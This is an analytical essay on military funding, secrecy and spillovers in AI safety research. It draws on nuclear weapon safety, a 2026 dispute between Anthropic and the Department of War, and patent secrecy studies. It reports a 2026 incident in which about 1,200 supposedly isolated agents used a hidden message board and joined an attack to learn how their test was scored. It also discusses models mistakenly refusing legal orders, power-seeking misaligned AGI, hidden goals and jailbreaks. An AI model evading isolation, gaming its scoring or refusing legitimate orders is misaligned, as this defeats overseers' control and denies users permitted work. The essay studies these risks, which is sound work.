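The electrical system entered the stockpile in 1977 and the new explosive in 1979, but older weapons stayed in service without them. Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, had urged the government in 1974 to modify older bombs or stop flying them. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how the Air Force resisted for years, preferring to spend the money on new weapons.

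In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of US nuclear weapons. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (December 1990), found that only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical system and about a quarter had the insensitive explosive. New computer calculations also suggested that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The panel wanted the electrical system in every weapon, and the insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores in every weapon that aircraft carried. It saw no technical reason to delay these changes further.

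The Navy turned down the safer explosive for the W88 warhead on its Trident II missile, even though the warheads sit around the missile's third-stage motor and an accident with the motor could set off their explosive. It chose conventional explosive and a more easily detonated propellant because safer materials would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. When the United States began producing refurbished W88s in 2021, it replaced the old explosive with fresh conventional explosive.

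Safety devices could also stop a weapon from working. In the W47 warhead on the Navy's Polaris missile, a neutron-absorbing wire prevented a nuclear explosion until a motor pulled it out. The wire could turn brittle and stick. By one estimate from 1966, three quarters of one version of the warhead were defective.

Many of the accidents that the safer designs could prevent would have happened on American soil, so much of the benefit was private to the United States, which had to pay for them. The improvements still took decades. The economic models of joint production treat a country as a single buyer, but here the armed services gave up range, payload or money for safety that mostly benefited people living near bases and flight paths. A defence ministry may therefore turn down safety research or safer equipment that would be worth funding for the country as a whole.

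### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear engineers had to prevent one clearly defined event, and they understood the physics of each barrier against it well enough to multiply the small probabilities of failure together. An AI model can fail in countless ways, and nobody knows how to build one from independent barriers like these. Testing alone is a poor substitute, because an armed force would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

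A nuclear weapon also normally sits unused, so its designers can make inaction the default, whereas a model that plans logistics or monitors radar has to act all the time.

The most important difference is that an AI model can refuse an order, while a nuclear weapon can't. For the weapon, "never" means never by accident or, with electronic locks, never without authorisation. Given the right codes, it should work even if the order is illegal. A dispute over limits on what an AI model may do for its military customer reached two American courts in 2026.

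### The Department of War and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, later gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

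Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could eventually remove the first objection, but they would make surveillance easier. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

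The Department's case was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the Department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, a spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and elected leaders and the officers under them answer for following it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier of essential technology makes operations less certain if it reserves control over lawful uses. Soldiers could die if a model refused a request during a battle.

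On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger, and the second that it was essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

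| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocked the two directives and one designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

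In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The law at issue concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model after deployment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect, and relied instead on a lack of trust.

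In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a different law, from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that it would add others to block work the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the law she applied, so the two rulings are compatible.

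The two rulings give different impressions of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency, and on an objection Anthropic had reportedly made to a military operation. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object.

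For now, the Department may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

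Two days later, Michael said in a television interview, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two restrictions in Lin's account. He also said the Department was not using Claude for war activities, although the military had used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

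The dispute shows that a supplier can lose a military customer over a safety limit even when the customer admires the product. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. The penalty did not ruin the company, which went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier that depended on military sales might have dropped the limit.

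### Obeying orders and refusing them

A nuclear weapon that does not respond to a valid order has failed, whereas a soldier who refuses an order to shoot prisoners has done his duty. An AI system that only obeys its operator is like the weapon, but one that also refuses some orders is more like the soldier and has to judge which orders to refuse.

A system is usually called reliable if it consistently does what its operator intends, so every refusal counts as a failure. Alignment is less clearly defined, because it refers to the goals of a system's developers or users, who may disagree. A model that refuses to help select targets could be aligned with its developer but unreliable for its military user.

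Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. A model can be trained to refuse illegal orders, but it may also refuse legal ones by mistake. Suppose a military model receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are illegal. If it refuses 90% of the illegal orders and 0.5% of the legal ones, it blocks 9 illegal orders and about 50 legal ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. A commander could then reasonably ask for a more obedient model, especially if a person already checked each order for legality.

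Research that reduced mistaken refusals would please both sides, but a defence ministry has less reason to pay for a model that refuses the ministry's own orders. It might pay for one to stop junior officers from committing crimes that would embarrass the country, while letting its leaders overrule the model. That arrangement would offer little protection against illegal orders from those leaders.

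The Department's fears give it a reason to fund alignment research on detecting hidden goals in models. According to Anthropic's court filing, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Hegseth's remaining concern was that the company might secretly build limits into a model before deployment, and that the Department's tests might miss them. Finding a restriction that a developer has hidden in a model is much like finding a harmful goal that nobody intended. Interpretability tools that find one could help find the other, and the Department would want them whichever supplier it used.

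### Alignment and misuse

A perfectly obedient AI system could still be dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while whoever controls aligned AGI might use it to take power from everyone else. They doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power.

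The first half of this dilemma depends on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would seek it. One objection is that moderate power may work as well as extreme power, and more specialised methods may work better than either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that many goals have no natural limit, and that a very capable system could pursue specialised methods and power at the same time. Another objection is that AGI may follow a collection of learned habits instead of maximising anything. They answer that it would still probably be able to plan, and that training selects useful habits, which may include seeking power. They admit that these arguments are speculative and would need extensive evidence.

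The second half depends on the claim that people cannot reliably misuse a system that ignores their wishes. A dictator, for example, could not build a regime on an AI that pursued its own goals. Making systems follow their operators' wishes more closely would therefore reduce the risk that they pursue their own goals but increase the risk that people misuse them.

Suppose an aligned AGI carries a risk m of catastrophic misuse, a misaligned one carries a risk t of taking over, and a is the chance that developers succeed in aligning it. The total risk is

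(1 − a)t + am

If the risk is 40% when alignment fails (t) and 10% from misuse when it succeeds (m), raising the chance of success (a) from 50% to 80% lowers the total risk from 25% to 16%. If m were 50%, the same progress on alignment would raise the total from 45% to 48%. Alignment research reduces the total risk only while misuse is the smaller danger, so good government and alignment research each make the other more valuable.

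This formula is too simple if systems can be aligned with some wishes and not with others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the problem a trade-off that researchers have to investigate case by case, because some methods could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without raising the risk of misuse. But they think many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse. To lower it, they recommend robustness, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance.

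Trained refusals are an obvious candidate, since a model that will not help anyone seize power is harder to misuse. But letting the developer choose what the model refuses moves some power from the state to a company, which Hegseth objected to, and if the state chooses instead, the refusals may not restrain the state. A country's private gain from alignment is also worth less to the rest of the world, and possibly to its own citizens, if it consists of more obedient weapons and police systems.

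### Alignment methods in the hands of censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about models already in use. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, because the methods don't determine what counts as harmful. Ball and Hackemann count such uses as misuse when they violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful people at everyone else's expense.

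They compare the main places where a developer or government can intervene:

| Method | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power | The model never learns the fact |
| Training on preferred answers or written rules | Access to the model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Lasting, but skilled users can get around it |
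| Hidden instructions and filters during use | Access to the running system and little expertise | Superficial and easy to change |

Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 more that the model must refuse. About half of the second group concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Filtering can also affect models that nobody meant to censor. Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through Chinese censorship. Ball and Hackemann also mention the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity, and Elon Musk's changes to the answers given by his own model, Grok.

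These cases are good evidence that censors use alignment methods, but weaker evidence that new alignment research helps them much. Governments censored newspapers and search engines without alignment research, and any competent programmer could write a crude filter that uses a list of banned words. A censor who already has a working filter gains little from another paper on training models with human feedback.

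This reply is less convincing for research on jailbreaks. Users can currently use jailbreaks to get political facts that a model was trained to censor, and a method that stopped all jailbreaks would block those facts as well as information about weapons. A government that wants to control speech therefore has its own reason to fund robustness research, and its citizens may lose more access to information as that research improves.

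Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it prevents serious harm. They propose competition among many models, audits of how developers have aligned them, and public education, and they want researchers to think more about misuse. Auditors could use the same interpretability tools that a defence ministry would want for finding hidden restrictions. Audits would help only in countries whose governments let auditors publish their findings.

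### Whether the military would get dependable systems

Another criticism is that the armed forces may not receive even the private benefit. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers and safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", without keeping their original meaning. Safety engineers traditionally decide what a system is for, list the ways it could hurt people, and check the risk against a limit that society has accepted. AI developers more often test what a model can do and how well it follows people's wishes. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will mistake good results on these tests for evidence of safety and put unreliable systems into weapons and critical infrastructure.

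Khlaaf and West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West say that no society has agreed on such a limit for AI, and that companies have instead appealed to a race with China and the danger of human extinction.

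The Department of War's rules for weapons are more reassuring because, on paper, capability tests have not replaced the older methods. The department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires developers to rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, then reduce the risk or have an official formally accept it. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to verify hardware and software and to test weapons under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy.

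Those methods are harder to apply to neural networks. For the most dangerous kinds of software, the safety standard calls for analysis of the design and the code as well as tests. Engineers can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from its code, so that part of the analysis would be impossible. Interpretability research might one day make it possible, which gives the Department a reason to fund this research even if it has no interest in superhuman systems.

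The criticism applies more to general-purpose models. The autonomous-weapons directive doesn't cover a chatbot that helps staff write plans or summarise intelligence, although a bad summary can also lead them to choose the wrong target. Lin's order describes how the Department and its cloud providers check each new Claude model. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human responses.

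Khlaaf and West object to using human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose 100 analysts and 100 copies of a model each miss 2% of enemy vehicles. The analysts will tend to miss different vehicles, so a colleague may notice the mistake, but the copies may all miss the same ones. An enemy who learned which vehicles the copies miss could paint all its vehicles to match, so the copies' errors could lose a battle even though their average error rate is the same as the analysts'.

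Official pressure for speed makes this more worrying. In the January 2026 memorandum that required "any lawful use" terms, Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. The Department had already halved the staff of its independent testing office. In 30 days, testers can run a set of prompts, but they probably can't analyse the hazards of every important use.

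Khlaaf and West are less convincing about who is lowering the standards. They blame developers and people worried about extinction for hurrying AI into the armed forces. Anthropic belongs to both groups and sold Claude to the military early, but in 2026 it said the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the buyer objected to that limit. Under Starr's division of labour, Anthropic would have published its estimate of how often Claude would choose the wrong target, and the government would have said publicly how many such mistakes it would accept.

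## Secrecy and the loss of benefits to other countries

If a government published how often its military AI chose the wrong target, researchers elsewhere could learn to avoid the same mistakes, but an enemy could also learn how to cause them. A defence ministry therefore has a reason to withhold its results, which is usually not true of a civilian funder. One country's safety research can protect other countries only if they can use it or if it makes the funder's own systems less dangerous to them. Secrecy can remove much of this public benefit while leaving the funder's private benefit intact.

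### How research stops being shared

Classification is the strictest restriction. Officials classify information when they judge that disclosing it would damage national security, and people who reveal it can go to prison. Export controls, which also cover unclassified technology, limit what a company or university may send abroad. They can also stop a professor from explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in the same laboratory. A research contract can add further limits, such as requiring the sponsor's approval before publication.

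Research can also stay private without any rule requiring it. A company may hold back a result because it would help a competitor, and an agency may do so because it would embarrass a minister. Neither has to give a reason, and outsiders may never learn that the work exists. Economists therefore know more about formal secrecy orders, which leave records, than about research withheld informally.

### The American rule of 1985

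In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology. They used export rules and other laws to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open science.

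President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. According to the White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985), the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and excludes companies' proprietary research and the design and production of products (Stony Brook University, *How is Fundamental Research Defined?*).

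According to COGR, an association of American research universities, the government is supposed to decide whether to classify a project before funding it. If it doesn't classify the project, export controls should not limit who takes part in, sees or publishes fundamental research at a university. The rule thus discourages officials from funding open research and restricting it later.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* describes a clause under which a university that accepted specific security controls on a government project could lose its freedom to publish. Universities objected that only classification was supposed to restrict publication. The Pentagon restated the rule in 2008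 and, perhaps because officials needed reminding, again in a later memorandum by Ashton Carter, then an under secretary. The First Amendment Coalition found the two restatements nearly identical.

The definition also depends on what scientists ordinarily publish. If most AI laboratories stopped publishing their safety methods, an official could argue that such work was no longer fundamental research.

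### What AI Forge's terms allow

DARPA's request for information on AI Forge describes the programme's research as fundamental, which under the 1985 rule suggests that the results will be published openly. DARPA also intends researchers to share their intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under a liberal open-source licence such as the MIT License, which lets anyone in the world use and change the software. DARPA says universities that won't accept a shared arrangement should not respond.

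However, a team that shared its work only with the other participants would meet the basic requirement, and a laboratory in Japan or Brazil would get nothing. DARPA also asked each university whether it could handle classified research and *controlled unclassified information*, which officials restrict without classifying. In another question, DARPA mentioned publication restrictions as a contract term that might slow an agreement. DARPA has not said it will impose such restrictions on AI Forge, but it is finding out who could work under them.

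DARPA's standard terms for research grants are more reassuring, because DARPA does not expect to place any publication restrictions on fundamental research. If a proposal does not qualify as fundamental research, the agency and the researchers can revise it until it does, or the researchers can accept restrictions in return for the money. A university team that wants to publish therefore has some protection if its AI Forge agreement follows these terms. The agreements will determine whether a sponsor may review a paper before publication, and for how long.

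AI Forge is less open in who can do the research. It is expected to require key staff to be American citizens or permanent residents, which is hard to reconcile with COGR's view that fundamental research should have no restrictions on participation. The requirement would also close off one way that knowledge spreads, in which foreign researchers learn a method on a project and take it home. According to GovSignals, the contractor Riverside Research sends calls for proposals to members of the forum. But DARPA has approved the list of challenges for unlimited public release, so foreign researchers can at least read the questions.

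### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence on how secrecy affects later research comes from American patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime programme under which the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The Office issued more than 11,000 orders, for about one application in 25, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An order suspended the patent. Inventors had no right to appeal, and those who broke an order risked two years in prison.

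The procedure favoured secrecy. Staff from four agencies reviewed each sensitive application, and any one of them could trigger a secrecy order. All four had to agree to lift an order early, which could take months. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe". Most of the remaining orders ended together in November 1945.

Gross tested whether secrecy reduced later invention, measuring this by how often later patents cited the secret ones. Officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading. Instead, he used the fact that secrecy ended for all of them on the same date, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical field, and looked at how the difference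 changed between 1940 and 1945. To check that the review itself wasn't responsible, he also used about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but not kept secret.

Among inventors without a government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later, after this adjustment. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had reviewed but left open, or among government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations were from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one. Secrecy seems to have suppressed follow-on work for a few years rather than permanently.

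Secrecy also made companies with a high share of secret patents more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and for those without government contracts. At Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed.

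But the orders achieved their purpose of keeping the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only after the orders ended. Some of the harm from this secrecy fell on American companies.

The findings on later invention have two weaknesses. Patents did not have to list earlier patents until 1947, so Gross could not observe citations during the war. Some companies may also have continued inventing without applying for patents.

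### Secret patents after 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the programme in peacetime. Orders under the Act last a year unless an agency renews them, and they can be appealed. Officials now rarely use the power. Gross reports 1,171 orders among 5.8 million patent applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), a study of patents filed between 1982 and 2000, gives a larger estimate of the harm. Inventors cannot cite a patent they cannot see, so the study examines the earlier inventions that the secret ones built on. Suppose an inventor improves a published radio antenna and the government makes the improvement secret. Other inventors can still see the original antenna but not the improvement that might have given them further ideas. If secrecy matters, fewer of them should build on the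 original.

The study compared 505 such originals with 1,244 others whose improvements the Patent Office had published. It matched them by technical field, year, whether the owner was American, and number of citations up to the secrecy order. When the improvement stayed secret for at least three years, the original received about 1.35 fewer citations during that time, a loss equal to 41% of the average. The loss was 45% when the count continued for five years after the improvement appeared. With a different statistical model, the two losses were 29% and 33%.

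Secrecy orders of less than a year had no detectable effect. That supports the explanation, because the Patent Office took more than a year to publish most patents anyway. The fall was also larger among companies that did no research for the Pentagon, so it probably wasn't caused only by defence firms choosing to keep their own work secret.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues left out citations from foreign inventors, so their estimate covers only the loss within the country that imposed the secrecy and excludes any loss to other countries. Neither patent study's percentages can be applied to AI safety, where researchers learn more from papers, shared code and colleagues than from patents. But both studies suggest that a government that hides research to protect a national advantage also slows its own country's researchers.

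### A discovery made twice

Other countries lose less from secrecy if someone else soon makes the same discovery. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public.

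GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already published the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method much like Cocks's in 1977. So although GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years, it delayed the world's use of it by perhaps four years. Public-key cryptography went on to protect online payments and private messages throughout the world.

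This is only one case, and we know about it because GCHQ eventually disclosed it. Nobody can count the secret discoveries that no outsider ever repeated. A four-year delay would also be long in AI. If a laboratory had found a safety method when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and released it four years later, the method would have come too late for several generations of models.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

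A country is sometimes safer if its rivals have the same safety technology. An unauthorised Soviet missile launch could have destroyed an American city, so the United States had a reason to want Soviet weapons under firm control. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered *permissive action links*, locks that open only with the right code, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, disclosed in a public speech that the locks existed and explained why they were useful, but not how to build them.

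The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses these locks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) to explain when states help their rivals with nuclear safety. The early locks were simple, so a rival's engineers needed little more than the idea. Later locks were more complex and closely tied to a weapon's design, so helping a rival install them would have required detailed discussions in which each side might learn too much about the other's weapons. The United States did not share the technology with China in the 1990s.

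The Soviet Union also put locks on its weapons, though it might have done so without American encouragement. Better locks can have a drawback, because a government that trusts them may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire, which is another form of risk compensation.

A lot of AI safety research resembles the early locks. A Chinese developer can learn from a published paper that training against a single safety test gives narrow results, without learning anything important about an American model. Auditing the Chinese developer's model for hidden goals would be more like installing a later lock, since the auditors would need access that the developer has good reason to refuse. Rivals should therefore find it easier to share general methods than to help each other with particular systems.

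### Tests of AI models that nobody publishes

Governments already know things about AI models that the public doesn't. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (May 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do without those safeguards. Only some of the results, such as those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are public.

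Some tests have to take place in classified settings. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need to know which of its answers are correct, and the information needed to judge that is secret. In October 2024 President Biden directed the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy to develop classified tests of models' cyber and nuclear capabilities. Some useful results can still be shared. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that recognises dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic published figures on how well it worked and offered the approach to other developers.

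Other results stay hidden for reasons unrelated to security. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (WIRED, August 2025) describes an exercise that the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run in October 2024. At a computer security conference in Virginia, teams spent two days trying to make several AI systems misbehave and found 139 new ways to do it. They also found weaknesses in the institute's guidance for managing AI risk. The institute wrote a report but didn't publish it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

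Outsiders were present at the exercise, so its existence was not secret. With access to the report, companies in other countries could have tested their own systems, and other governments could have avoided copying the weaknesses in the guidance. Because there was no formal secrecy order, they also had nothing to appeal.

The investigations of the Hugging Face break-in show how much a developer can disclose. In August 2026, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a technical report, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. Any developer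 that runs large groups of agents can now look for hidden message boards and protect its scoring system.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published the following month, warns of much the same failure. Chinese regulators may have learned of it from the American reports or from earlier press coverage, but they could not have learned of it from the incident if OpenAI had concealed it.

The American government responded less openly. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". If the measures work, American companies may adopt them while developers elsewhere remain exposed to the same failures.

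### When secrecy is justified

The best reason for secrecy is that attackers can use some safety results. A working jailbreak, for example, exposes a model's weakness and shows how to exploit it. Publishing a reliability method could also help a rival improve its weapons. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, releasing a modest safety improvement could lead states to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

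These reasons apply much more strongly to some research than to other research. The ratings below are judgements.

| Result | Case for secrecy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks and other unfixed flaws | Strong until developers fix them | Attackers could use them immediately |
| Correct answers in tests of weapons knowledge | Strong and lasting | They could help someone build the weapon |
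| Defences of a particular military system | Strong while the system is in use | An enemy could look for a way around them |
| Exact test questions and monitoring rules | Moderate | Later models could learn them from published text |
| General methods for making agents consistent | Moderate | They would improve rivals' weapons, but also everyone's hospitals and banks |
| Interpretability methods | Usually weak | They help developers find hidden faults, though some also make safeguards easier to remove |
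| Ways to detect deception or oversee superhuman systems | Usually weak | A country is safer if its rivals use them too |
| Investigations of past incidents | Weak once the flaws are fixed | Others can avoid the same failure |

The research that defence ministries have most reason to fund, on dependable weapons and resistance to attack, is also the research they have most reason to keep secret. Governments could therefore favour work on near-term reliability and withhold part of it from other countries.

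Officials can often withhold the dangerous part of a result and publish the rest. They could publish the method behind a weapons test without its answers, or describe a type of jailbreak after developers have fixed it. Expiry dates on secrecy orders would also help. During the Second World War, one agency could impose secrecy but four had to agree to end it. The 1951 Act at least requires an agency to renew its order every year.

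### What lower spillovers cost

The earlier numerical example can show how much secrecy matters. One country spent 16 on reliability research. Spending R produced a global benefit of 10√R, of which the country received 20%, and a private benefit of 6√R. Suppose now that half of the global benefit comes from the country's own AI systems becoming safer, which helps its neighbours even if they never see the research. The other half comes from foreign developers using the results. If secrecy lets through only a share s of that second half, the global benefit is

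(5 + 5s)√R

| Share of foreign use that remains (s) | Global benefit from spending 16 | Spending needed for a global benefit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 16 |
| 50% | 30 | about 28 |
| 25% | 25 | about 41 |
| 0% | 20 | 64 |

Complete secrecy halves the global benefit, and the country would have to spend four times as much to make up for it.

The country bears little of this loss. Its 20% share of the global benefit falls from 8 to 4, while other countries' share falls from 32 to 16. If secrecy gave it an advantage over its rivals worth 5, it would choose secrecy, even though other countries would lose 16 in addition to any harm the advantage did them.

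Secrecy could even increase research spending while making the world worse off. Suppose secrecy raises the private benefit from 6√R to 8√R, because rivals can no longer copy the results, and ends all foreign use. The country now values the research at √R + 8√R = 9√R, so it spends about 20 instead of 16, but the global benefit falls from 40 to 22.5. A larger national budget for AI safety therefore doesn't prove that other countries benefit more.

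The example leaves out the loss of follow-on inventions found in the patent studies, which would make secrecy more harmful at home and abroad. It also assumes that foreign use of the research is always beneficial. Foreign use of a working jailbreak or the answers to a weapons test could do more harm than good, and secrecy would then raise the global benefit.
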